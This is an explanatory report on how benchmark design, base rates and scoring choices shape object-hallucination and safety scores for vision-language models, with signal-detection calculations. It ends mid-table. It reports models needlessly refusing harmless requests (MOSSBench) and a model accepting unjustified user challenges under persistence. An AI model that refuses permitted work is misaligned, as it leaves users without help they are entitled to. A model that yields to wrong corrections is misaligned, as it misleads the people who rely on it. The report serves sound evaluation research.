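# How benchmark design shapes hallucination and safety scores for vision-language models

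## How vision-language models are tested for hallucination and safety

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and documents, and help read medical scans. Researchers have extensively studied two of their failings. The models mention or accept the presence of objects that are not in the picture, which researchers call object hallucination, and they sometimes help with harmful requests that they should refuse. Researchers measure both failings with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score depends both on the model and on how the benchmark's builders chose what to ask, how to word it, and what to count as a good answer.

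*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph that shows a table but no chair. A tester could ask "Is there a chair?" and look for a no, ask "What colour is the chair?" and look for an answer that points out there is no chair, or write "Describe the image" and check whether the description mentions a chair. All three test the same weakness, so one might expect a model that does well on one to do well on the others.

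Khayatan and colleagues tested two older open models on three established benchmarks. POPE uses yes/no questions, CP-Bench includes questions that assume an absent object is present, and CHAIR counts the objects mentioned in free descriptions that are absent from the image.

| Model | POPE: correct answers | CP-Bench: answers that did not accept the absent object | CHAIR: descriptions with at least one absent object |
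|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 86.93% | 19.19% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 87.55% | 0.54% | 53.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 scored slightly higher than Qwen2-VL on the yes/no questions. When a question presupposed an object that wasn't in the picture, Qwen2-VL answered as if it were there about four times in five, and LLaVA-1.5 did so almost every time. LLaVA-1.5 was also clearly worse at describing pictures.

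The three benchmarks should be compared with caution because they use different images and questions. Khayatan and colleagues also built HalluScope, a benchmark that asks both a plain question and a presupposing question about the same image and the same absent object. On HalluScope, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 85.3% of the plain questions correctly and 58.0% of the presupposing ones. A good part of the gap in the table may therefore come from the choice of material, but 27 points remain when the image and object stay the same.

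### What the models are and what counts as object hallucination

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe how these models are usually built. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and a connecting network converts those numbers into a form the language model can use. The large language model, the kind of system behind text chatbots, then produces the answer. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text. They then train the combined system on images with captions, and finally on instructions and questions about particular images.

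This construction is one reason a model might mention a chair when describing a room without one. Tables and chairs occur together in the training data, so a table in the scene makes "chair" a likely word whatever the rest of the picture shows. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations in current models come from such expectations and from the wording of the prompt, and fewer from failing to recognize what is in the image.

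Object hallucination here means stating or accepting that an object is in an image when it is not. The wider literature uses "hallucination" more broadly. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) separates answers that conflict with the image from answers that conflict with established knowledge, such as a wrong name for a famous building. It then divides conflicts with the image into three levels: objects, their attributes, and the scene as a whole, which includes relations between objects. A model that gives the wrong colour for a chair in the image has made an attribute error, not hallucinated an object.

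Ordinary question sets about images are poorly suited to detecting object hallucination because they hardly ever ask about something absent. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2023) found that only about 0.4% of the questions in existing collections had an answer like "none", "nobody" or "zero". A model could do very well on such a collection without ever giving that kind of answer, so purpose-built tests are needed.

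### Yes/no questions and free descriptions

In a yes/no test, the designer picks the object and the model has two permitted answers, so a short program can score the reply by looking for "yes" or "no". In a test of free descriptions, the model's output determines which objects come up, and a person or an automated system has to find those objects in the text and compare them with what is in the picture.

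CHAIR, a method from 2018, does the comparison by matching words. It searches the description for the names of 80 kinds of object, and their synonyms, and checks each match against human annotations of the image. It yields two rates, the share of all mentioned objects that are absent from the image and the share of descriptions that contain at least one absent object. Papers give different formulas for the second rate. Li and colleagues divide by the number of captions, while Khayatan and colleagues and *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) print a formula that divides by the number of sentences. The two formulas give the same result for one-sentence captions but can differ widely for long descriptions. The figures from Khayatan and colleagues appear to be shares of captions despite the printed formula, since they used 500 images and every value they give for this rate is a multiple of 0.2%,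 which is one caption in 500 (the report's own inference).

Word matching also produces errors. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that CHAIR counts "toilet seat" as a chair, because "seat" is on its list of synonyms. It also counts a person when a description of a fruit display says the arrangement would appeal to shoppers. They instead give the finished description to several language models, which answer, for each kind of object, whether the text implies that the object is in the image. AMBER, another benchmark, comes with its own annotations. According to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), it has 1,004 manually selected images, the prompt "Describe this image." and, for each image, a list of absent objects that a model might plausibly add.

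Researchers disagree about whether a model's yes/no answers match its descriptions. Li and colleagues checked this for two models from 2023. InstructBLIP answered no about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no about 1,445 objects and mentioned 5 of them. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that yes/no answers reflect what a model has picked up from the image.

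Kaul and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view a year later. In one of their examples, a model correctly answers that a picture of a fruit shop contains no apples and no oranges. When asked to describe the same picture in detail, it mentions apples on the left and oranges in the middle. Across 11 models, the rankings on the paper's description test and on POPE had a correlation of just 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

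These findings can be reconciled. InstructBLIP's captions averaged about eight words in the tests that Li and colleagues ran, which leaves little room to contradict an earlier "no" answer. Kaul and colleagues asked for detail, and most of the models they tested produced descriptions with a median length of around 500 characters. A model's descriptions can also mostly agree with its yes/no answers even when models rank differently on the two tests. Eleven models is a small sample for a rank correlation, but the result casts doubt on using a yes/no score in place of a test of descriptions.

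### POPE, the standard yes/no test

Li and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) because they found caption tests unstable. When they changed the request from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the share of mentioned objects that LLaVA had hallucinated rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. LLaVA's POPE score varied by only two points across four wordings of the yes/no question. This is weaker evidence of POPE's stability than it seems, because LLaVA answered yes to more than 95% of the questions, and a model that nearly always answers yes will get similar scores however the questions are worded.

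The test uses 500 photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection in which human annotators labelled 80 kinds of object. Each photograph has at least three labelled objects and comes with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", for a total of 3,000 questions. The expected answer is yes for the three questions about objects labelled in that photograph, and no for the three about objects not labelled in it.

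POPE has three versions (random, popular and adversarial), which differ in how the designers picked the absent objects to ask about. All three use the same photographs and the same 1,500 yes-questions (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025, *RePOPE*). The 9,000 questions that papers often quote therefore include each yes-question three times, and at most 6,000 are distinct (this report's own count).

Every answer falls into one of four classes. Neuhaus and Hein obtained the counts below for InternVL2.5-8B, an open model from 2024, on the adversarial version of POPE with its original labels.

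| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Object present (1,500 questions) | Hit: 1,381 | Miss: 119 |
| Object absent (1,500 questions) | False yes: 346 | Correct no: 1,154 |

Three rates summarise the table. The hit rate (H), which many papers call recall, is the share of questions about present objects to which the model answers yes, here 1,381 out of 1,500, or 92.1%. The false-yes rate (F) is the share of questions about absent objects to which the model answers yes, here 346 out of 1,500, or 23.1%. It corresponds most directly to object hallucination. The yes rate is the share of all questions to which the model answers yes, here 1,727 out of 3,000, or 57.6%. When a test has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects, the yes rate is exactly halfway between H and F.

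Li and colleagues' main score is F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of the model's yes answers that are right. They also report accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, and list the yes rate for reference.

POPE is still regularly used. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes it as a set of questions about images from COCO and two other collections, scored by accuracy and F1. *When Looking Is Not Enough* adds the instruction "Please answer yes or no." to each question. This addresses a problem Li and colleagues had acknowledged, that models sometimes reply without using either word. The paper also uses CHAIR, along with tests of general ability that check whether reducing hallucination has made the model worse at other tasks.

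### The basic safety test

The simplest safety test is a set of requests that a model should refuse. Each request pairs an image with text, such as a photograph of a front door with a question about how to break in unnoticed. The score is the share of requests the model refuses, so higher is better.

A model's refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) counts any direct attempt at the question as compliance, whether or not the answer is right. It counts a response as a refusal if the model states that it cannot help, or if it offers only general guidance or a different suggestion without addressing the question. Human raters who applied these criteria agreed with one another 97.8% of the time. Using GPT-4V as an automatic judge sometimes gave different results, such as a refusal rate of 55% for Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 65.33% from the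 human raters.

MOSSBench applies these criteria to 300 harmless requests, so a lower refusal rate is better on this main set. Each request has some feature that might trigger a needless refusal. In one, a girl holds a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage". The benchmark's designers also made a harmful counterpart by adding explicit malice to the same scenarios, but they warn that this second set is too narrow to serve as a safety benchmark on its own.

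The four classes of answer in POPE carry over to safety, where a model can refuse or comply with a harmful request, and refuse or comply with a harmless one. A safety benchmark needs both kinds of request because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone. Similarly, a model that always answered no could pass a yes/no hallucination test that asked only about absent objects.

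### The design choices

Anyone who builds a test of either kind has to settle most of the following:

- The designer sets the base rate, which is the share of questions about objects that are present or, in a safety test, the share of requests that are harmful.
- The choice of score determines how far a model can gain simply by answering yes more or less often.
- A designer can check that an "absent" object is really absent, or can infer its absence from a missing label.
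- Absent objects can be random ones or ones that fit the scene, like the chair beside the table.
- The wording can leave the object's presence open or take it for granted.
- Questions also vary in tone and in the pressure they put on the model, and the answer format may leave no room for "there is no chair".
- For free descriptions, the designer decides whether to measure coverage, the share of what is in the image that the answer mentions, and how to score a model that declines to answer.
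- For safety tests, the designer decides whether to include harmless requests and whether to report a utility score, a measure of how useful the answers are, beside the refusal rate.

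## Base rates and the tendency to answer yes

Half of POPE's questions ask about objects that are in the photograph, so its base rate is 50%. If Li and colleagues had chosen 10% or 90% instead, a model that answered each kind of question exactly as before would have received different scores. The base rate matters most for models that lean towards one answer. For example, a tendency to answer yes lowers a model's score much more when yes is usually wrong than when it is usually right.

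### Accuracy, precision and F1

Let π stand for the base rate (a share between 0 and 1, not the number 3.14). As before, H is the hit rate and F is the false-yes rate. Out of all the questions in a test, a share πH are correct yes answers and a share (1 − π)F are false ones. The usual scores follow from these two quantities:

- Accuracy is πH + (1 − π)(1 − F).
- Precision, the share of yes answers that are right, is πH / (πH + (1 − π)F).
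- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate, is 2πH / (π + πH + (1 − π)F).

All three contain π. H and F do not, since each describes the model's answers to one kind of question.

The effect is easiest to see with a model that ignores the image and always answers yes. Its H and F are both 1, so its accuracy and precision equal π and its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). Its F1 is therefore 0.67 on a balanced test like POPE, 0.95 at a base rate of 90%, and 0.18 at a base rate of 10%. A model that always answers no has an accuracy of 1 − π and an F1 of zero, because it never gives a correct yes.

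Even on a balanced test, a model that always answers yes gets a very different F1 from one that always answers no. A model that ignores the image and answers yes to a random half of the questions gets an F1 of 0.50 there. If it answers yes to every question, its F1 rises to 0.67 while its accuracy stays at 50%.

Some current tests are unbalanced. *MACD* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing hallucination in video models, includes a POPE-style test on video clips. The baseline has a hit rate of 0.96, a false-yes rate of 40%, a precision of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.70. The new method raises F1 to 0.80. These figures imply a base rate of about 34%. At a base rate of 50%, the same hit and false-yes rates would give an F1 of 0.81 for the baseline and 0.87 for the new method (this report's calculation), so the gain would shrink from ten points to about six. The baseline's 0.70 is also not directly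 comparable with an F1 from ordinary POPE, because the two tests have different mixes of questions.

### Two models with almost the same F1

Neuhaus and Hein list results for 17 open models on POPE with its original labels, some of which are wrong. Averaged over the three versions of the test, InternVL2.5-26B has an F1 of 90.1% and Ovis2-8B has 90.0%, so the two are nearly tied on POPE's main score.

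InternVL2.5-26B has a hit rate of 93.5% and a false-yes rate of 14.4%, compared with 86.0% and 5.1% for Ovis2-8B. The table applies these rates to three base rates and adds a model that always answers yes. Its figures are this report's own calculations from the published counts.

| Base rate | Score | InternVL2.5-26B | Ovis2-8B | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Accuracy | 86.3% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
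| 10% | Precision | 41.8% | 65.3% | 10.0% |
| 10% | F1 | 57.8% | 74.3% | 18.2% |
| 50% | Accuracy | 89.5% | 90.5% | 50.0% |
| 50% | Precision | 86.6% | 94.4% | 50.0% |
| 50% | F1 | 89.9% | 90.0% | 66.7% |
| 90% | Accuracy | 92.7% | 86.9% | 90.0% |
| 90% | Precision | 98.3% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| 90% | F1 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 94.7% |

A base rate of 10% is realistic. If a program checked a photograph for all 80 kinds of object in COCO, the base rate would be 10% whenever the photograph contained eight of them. Out of 1,000 questions at this rate, 100 would be about objects that are present. InternVL2.5-26B would give about 93 correct yes answers and 130 false ones, so most of its yes answers would be wrong. Ovis2-8B would give about 86 correct yes answers and 46 false ones.

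At a base rate of 90%, the order reverses, and a model that did not use the image would beat Ovis2-8B on both accuracy and F1.

The table's F1 scores at 50% differ slightly from the published ones because Neuhaus and Hein averaged the F1 scores of the three versions, while the table uses F1 computed from the average counts. This difference in method is enough to put Ovis2-8B ahead, so a gap of 0.1 points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

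A balanced test hides the difference between these models because misses and false yes answers offset each other in the score. InternVL2.5-26B makes 112 fewer misses than Ovis2-8B but about 141 more false yes answers, so their F1 scores are nearly the same. Many other combinations of H and F would also give 90%. Without H and F, nobody can work out how either model would perform at a different base rate.

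Readers can sometimes calculate the missing rates from other reported scores. Recall is the same as H, and on a balanced test F equals H(1 − P)/P, where P is precision. Accuracy (A) and F1 together are also enough, since H equals F1 × (1 − A)/(1 − F1), but this second method can be inaccurate. Applied to the rounded averages for InternVL2.5-26B, it gives a hit rate of 95.6% instead of 93.5%.

Current papers vary in how many measures they report for POPE. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* lists accuracy and F1, *Beyond Logits* (2026) also lists precision and recall, and *TGIF* (2026) adds the yes rate. None of the three papers lists the false-yes rate.

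Recalculating for a new base rate assumes that H and F stay the same, which is reasonable only if the kind of question does too. InternVL2.5-26B has a false-yes rate of 4.0% on the random version of POPE and 24.1% on the adversarial version, which asks about absent objects that tend to fit the scene. At a base rate of 10%, its precision would be 72% with random absent objects and 30% with adversarial ones. The 42% in the table is for an even mix of the three versions.

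### Sensitivity and criterion

InternVL2.5-26B answers yes more readily than Ovis2-8B. It may be worse at telling present objects from absent ones, or it may tell them apart equally well but need less evidence to answer yes. Signal detection theory, developed to study human perception, can separate these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence that the object is present. The amount varies from question to question, and on average it is higher when the object is there. The model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two numbers then describe its behaviour:

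- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is the distance between the average evidence for present objects and the average for absent ones, in standard deviations.
- The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means a leaning towards yes, and a positive c a leaning towards no.

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

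For InternVL2.5-26B, z(H) is 1.51 and z(F) is −1.06, so d′ is 2.57 and c is −0.23. For Ovis2-8B, z(H) is 1.08 and z(F) is −1.64, so d′ is 2.72 and c is +0.28. The two models are about equally good at telling present from absent objects, with Ovis2-8B slightly ahead, but InternVL2.5-26B is biased toward answering yes and Ovis2-8B toward answering no.

The point is clearer when each version of POPE is considered separately. The F1 scores below come from Neuhaus and Hein, and d′ and c were calculated for this report.

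| Version and model | H | F | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% | 4.0% | 94.7% | 3.26 | +0.12 |
| Random, Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 1.5% | 91.7% | 3.26 | +0.55 |
| Adversarial, InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% | 24.1% | 85.9% | 2.22 | −0.40 |
| Adversarial, Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 8.8% | 88.3% | 2.43 | +0.14 |

On the random version, InternVL2.5-26B ranks first of the 17 models by F1 and Ovis2-8B ranks ninth, three points lower. Their sensitivity is the same to two decimal places, so under the theory's assumptions the gap comes entirely from Ovis2-8B's stronger tendency to answer no.

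In the table, c for InternVL2.5-26B falls from +0.12 to −0.40 between the two versions, although the model and the yes-questions are the same and only the absent objects differ. Harder absent objects produce more evidence of presence, which shifts the midpoint from which c is measured. The drop in c therefore does not mean that the model became more inclined to say yes.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, raise the same problem for text models that must decide whether to act. They point out that a criterion estimated from yes/no labels depends on each benchmark's mix of examples, so researchers can't compare it across benchmarks. They instead use simple physical situations, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, where a rule computes how much the action would help, so every model has the same zero point.

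Dong and colleagues also found that a model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" can partly reflect a preference for the word itself. They reversed some questions, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant going ahead. Of 16 models, four had a strong preference for answering "no" but a nearly neutral threshold for evidence. The other 12 were still reluctant to act after the researchers corrected for word preference. A test that uses only one wording, like POPE's "Is there a chair in the image?", cannot distinguish a preference for a word from a shifted threshold for evidence.

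### What the two numbers show in recent work

A few papers from 2026 report d′ and c for vision-language models. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models two animal photographs side by side and asked whether they showed the same individual. Half of the pairs did. On pairs chosen without regard to appearance, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a d′ of 0.655 and an accuracy of 55.9%, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B had a d′ of 0.696 and an accuracy of 63.6%. The accuracy gap seems to overstate the difference in ability, because the small model's d′ would have allowed roughly 63% accuracy with a neutral threshold (this report's calculation).

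Seventeen of the 18 models tended to answer yes, and this tendency grew as the pairs became harder. For the hardest set, Rayeed and colleagues paired similar-looking photographs of different animals and different-looking photographs of the same animal. On this set, 17 models had a negative d′, meaning that they answered yes more often when the animals were different than when they were the same. Random guessing would give a d′ near zero. The negative values suggest that the models relied on overall resemblance, which was misleading in this set.

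*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) reports the opposite tendency. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B assessed photographs of buildings after earthquakes, it flagged only 27% of the unsafe ones and raised no false alarms. Its d′ was 1.52 and its criterion, c, was +1.35. Zhou then altered the model's internal activity along a direction associated with fear, which raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged to 75.7%. The criterion fell by 1.52, and d′ fell by 0.49. The model caught more unsafe buildings because it flagged buildings more readily, while its judgement of damage had not improved. The test included only 65 buildings, so these values are approximate.

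Work on text-only models supports the idea that the leaning can change while sensitivity (d′) stays roughly the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that attempts to bias the answers mainly affected the criterion (c), where it could move at all, and concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), users challenged a model's answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. When users appealed to authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro accepted 55.5% of the justified challenges and 5.3% of the unjustified ones. When users simply persisted, it accepted 82.8% and 21.3%. The estimate of d′ was 1.724 in both cases, while c fell from +0.73 to −0.07. The exact match in d′ is partly luck, since each estimate has an uncertainty of roughly ±0.3 to 0.4, but the change in c is well outside the error.

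The same formulas work for safety tests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. It finds that system prompts change a model's overall tendency to refuse more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

### The assumptions behind d′

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence for present objects and for absent ones follows normal curves with the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ changes when the threshold moves, even though the model's ability stays the same.

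This matters for the comparison of InternVL2.5-26B and Ovis2-8B. If the evidence for present objects were about a third more spread out than the evidence for absent ones, a single model could produce both sets of results by moving its threshold, and the difference between 2.57 and 2.72 would mean nothing (the report's own calculation). One pair of rates per model isn't enough to rule that out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) argues for estimating the two spreads separately, using results at several thresholds. It also found that temperature, which controls how random a text model's output is, changes sensitivity as well as the threshold, so varying temperature doesn't isolate the threshold's effect.

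Rates of 0% and 100% cause a practical problem, because z is infinite there. The usual remedy adds half an answer to each count of yes answers and one to each total:

- H = (hits + 0.5) / (questions about present objects + 1)
- F = (false yes answers + 0.5) / (questions about absent objects + 1)

When a raw rate is 0 or 1, the corrected result depends heavily on the size of the test, as Zhou's figures show. The model flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the other 28. After the correction, the hit rate (H) is 10.5/38, or 27.6%, and the false-alarm rate (F) is 0.5/29, or 1.7%. These rates give the published d′ of 1.52. By this report's own calculation, a test ten times as large with the same raw rates would give a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about 1.8.

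*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more serious case, an experiment in which every text model had a hit rate of 100%. The corrected hit rate was the same for all models, so d′ and c both depended only on the false-alarm rate and could no longer separate sensitivity from response bias. A yes/no test has the same defect if the best models never miss an object.

Balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, doesn't depend on the base rate or on normal curves, but a model's leaning toward yes or no still affects it. For GPT-6 Luna Pro, it would be 75% under appeals to authority and 81% under persistence, even though d′ is the same for both. Models with opposite leanings can also have similar balanced accuracies. Dong and colleagues found values of 0.65 and 0.64 for two models on a test of when to use a tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the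 other used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

Calculating the area under the curve requires a graded score for each question, such as the probability that the model assigns to "yes". A researcher plots H against F for every possible threshold and measures the area below the curve. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen question about a present object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question about an absent one. Because the area does not depend on the choice of threshold, it does not show which threshold the model actually uses. A user who sees only yes or no answers therefore still needs H and F.

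### Tests with only one right answer

In some tests the base rate is zero. NOPE, the benchmark by Lovenia and colleagues, has questions such as "Where is the spoon in the picture?" for pictures without a spoon, and every correct answer is a word like "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". A model that always gave such an answer would score 100% without using the images. No analysis of those questions alone could distinguish that model from one with perfect vision, because the questions contain no information about H.

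Lovenia and colleagues addressed this by also scoring models on about 18,000 ordinary questions, roughly the same number as those with a negative answer. None of the ten models from 2023 or earlier that they tested came close to always giving a negative answer. The best of them, GIT, gave a negative answer to 17.9% of the questions that required one and answered 41.0% of the ordinary questions correctly. PromptCap scored 1.7% and 32.7%. Some of the failures may be due to phrasing, since the scoring gives no credit for "There is no spoon in the picture".

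The second score guards against a model that denies everything, but it isn't a substitute for H. The ordinary questions come from other collections and ask about other things, so a d′ computed from the two scores would mean little.

Tests in which the correct answer is always yes can also inflate the scores of models that tend to say yes. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, tested Gemini Flash models on genuine optical illusions and on pictures altered so that the illusion no longer held. Without extra tools, the models were nearly perfect on the genuine illusions and well below chance on the altered ones, so testing only genuine illusions would have revealed almost no errors.

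A heavily unbalanced test has much the same weakness. Rayeed and colleagues had bird photographs with 312 yes/no attributes each, most of them absent. A model that always answered no would do well if asked about each attribute, so the researchers asked what colour the wing was instead of whether it was brown.

### HallusionBench's measures of bias

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, tried to measure the leaning directly. Their benchmark has 1,129 hand-written yes/no questions about charts, maps, illusions and other images, many of which exist in an original and an edited version. Besides accuracy, they report two measures of bias:

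- The Yes Percentage Difference is the model's yes rate minus the base rate. In the notation used here it equals (1 − π)F − π(1 − H), the share of false yes answers minus the share of misses. Guan and colleagues treat 0 as unbiased.
- The False Positive Ratio is the share of the model's wrong answers that are yes, or (1 − π)F / ((1 − π)F + π(1 − H)). They treat 0.5 as unbiased.

Both measures depend on the base rate, and HallusionBench is not balanced. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) report a base rate of 42.17% for the 951 questions they used in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*. In Guan and colleagues' results, a baseline that picks yes or no at random scores 0.08 and 0.57 on the two measures. Random guessing favors neither answer, so the published neutral values of 0 and 0.5 are slightly off.

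The neutral value of the False Positive Ratio is 1 − π, which is 0.58 here, because F equals 1 − H when c is zero (the report's own derivation). This value does not depend on how many mistakes the model makes. The 2023 version of GPT-4V scored 0.58 and Claude 3 scored 0.57, so neither leaned noticeably towards yes or no. Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.48, the closest of all the models to Guan and colleagues' ideal of 0.5, but it leaned towards no relative to the neutral value of 0.58. Unclear answers may explain part of that lean, because they usually count as wrong without counting as yes. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 0.75 and had a yes rate 26 points above the base rate, so it leaned towards yes by both measures.

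These measures deserve to be used more often. *TGIF*, for instance, reports three kinds of accuracy for HallusionBench but neither measure of bias. One of the three is accuracy on groups of related images, where a model gets credit only if it answers the same question correctly for every image in the group. If the correct answer changes between images, a model that always answers yes gets no credit for that group. Chan and colleagues used a similar score for pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 89.8% of their HallusionBench questions. It answered 45.6% of all the questions correctly, but got both members of a pair right only 9.8% of the time.

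### Is a balanced set fair?

The obvious defence of POPE is that its balanced set favours neither answer. A model that always answers yes and one that always answers no both get 50% accuracy. Balance also lets researchers estimate H and F about equally well, because there are 1,500 questions of each kind. A test of the same size with a base rate of 10% would have only 300 questions for estimating H.

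The defence holds for accuracy. It fails for F1, POPE's main score, which gives 67% to one constant answer and 0% to the other.

Weighting both kinds of error equally is also less neutral than it sounds. On a balanced test, accuracy is highest with the threshold at c = 0. At a base rate of π, assuming equal spreads, it is highest at c = ln((1 − π)/π)/d′, which is about +0.85 for InternVL2.5-26B at a base rate of 10%. Moving the model's threshold there would raise its accuracy from 86% to 95% but reduce its hit rate to 67% (the report's own calculation). At its present threshold, it would be less accurate than a model that always answered no, which would score 90%. Zhou notes that a missed hazard can have far worse consequences than an unnecessary inspection, which is a reason to accept more false alarms than would maximize accuracy.

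Evidence from text models suggests that telling the model the base rate may not reliably solve this problem. In *Represented but misread*, pretrained models without further training adjusted too little to a stated base rate, and some models with further training adjusted too much. Rewording the same information cut the adjustment nearly in half for one version of Gemma 3 4B, from 10.65 to 5.61 in log-odds.

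A model's tendency to answer yes also varies from one balanced test to another. Chan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 42% of the questions in MME, which covers subjects such as landmarks and artworks, and to 53% in POPE. In Winoground, where the model must check captions that differ only in word order, it answered yes to 95%. They suggest that the model falls back on yes when a rough impression of the image isn't enough to answer the question. A yes rate near 50% on POPE is not evidence that a model will be neutral on harder questions.

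Balancing questions about present and absent objects is a sensible way to collect data, but it doesn't justify publishing only a single score. If a benchmark reports the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) for each type of absent object, readers can calculate precision at the base rate they expect in their own use. They can also see whether one model is better than another or just says yes more often.

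## Score gains that come from answering yes more or less often

A method for reducing hallucination can raise a model's POPE score just by changing how often the model answers yes. Contrastive decoding, a popular family of such methods, is the best-studied case, because researchers have compared it with sham methods that have no mechanism for reducing hallucination.

### How contrastive decoding works

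A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Contrastive decoding changes the scores before that conversion:

1. Run the model on the real image and question, and record the scores.
2. Run it again on a degraded version of the input, and record those scores too.
3. Compute new scores as (1 + α) × the real scores − α × the degraded scores. The strength α is usually 1.
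4. Choose the next token from the new scores.

Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced it to reduce models' reliance on expectations, such as that a chair will be beside a table. With a noisy image, the model should rely more on those expectations, so subtracting the resulting scores from those for the original image should remove their influence. Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD), from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), leaves the image unchanged and adds a misleading instruction. Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) discards most of the image inside the model and keeps the parts that received the least attention.

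The answer to a yes/no question depends on the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Suppose this difference is −0.5 with the real image, so the model would answer no, and −2 with the noisy one. With α = 1, the new difference is 2 × (−0.5) − (−2) = +1, and the answer becomes yes. The subtraction therefore pushes a model towards yes if noise makes it more likely to answer no.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that noise usually makes the model answer yes less often. On the random version of POPE with COCO photographs (COCO Random), LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 39.2% of the questions with the real images and 28.2% with the noisy ones. They argue that the model misses objects hidden by the noise and does not start imagining others, although the theory behind VCD requires it to.

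### Recovering the two rates

With VCD, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on COCO Random rose from 87.1% to 88.6%, and its yes rate from 39.2% to 46.4%. On the adversarial questions about GQA, another photograph collection, its yes rate rose from 54.0% to 63.3%, but its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Both comparisons used greedy decoding, in which the model always gives its most likely answer.

On a balanced test, accuracy and the yes rate are enough to recover H and F:

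- H − F = 2 × accuracy − 1
- H + F = 2 × yes rate

Adding the two equations gives H = accuracy + yes rate − ½, and subtracting them gives F = yes rate − accuracy + ½. If the published figures have one decimal place, each result is within 0.1 points of the true value. Calculating H and F this way is much safer than calculating them from accuracy and F1.

By this report's calculation, VCD raised H on COCO Random from 76.3% to 85.0% and F from 2.1% to 7.8%. With 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones, that is about 130 more hits and 85 more false yes answers. Accuracy improved because the extra hits outnumbered the extra errors, although the model said yes to almost four times as many absent objects. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.75 to 2.46.

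The same calculation explains why VCD helps on some versions of POPE and hurts on others.

| COCO version | Accuracy, greedy → VCD | H, greedy → VCD | F, greedy → VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1% → 88.6% | 76.3% → 85.0% | 2.1% → 7.8% |
| Popular | 85.8% → 86.2% | 76.2% → 85.0% | 4.6% → 12.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.6% → 81.9% | 76.2% → 85.0% | 9.0% → 21.2% |

The accuracies come from Yin and colleagues, and the rates were calculated for this report. As expected, H is almost identical across the three versions, because they use the same yes-questions. VCD gains the same hits on each version, but it adds more false yes answers as the absent objects become more plausible.

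The 2023 paper on VCD reported half of this pattern. It attributed the F1 gains for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL mainly to higher recall (H), which it interpreted as a sign that the models detected objects better. A rise in H supports that interpretation only if F doesn't also rise.

### Two sham methods

Yin and colleagues next built two methods that simply make a model answer yes more often. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO Random, with the last four columns calculated for this report.

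| Method | Accuracy | Yes rate | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
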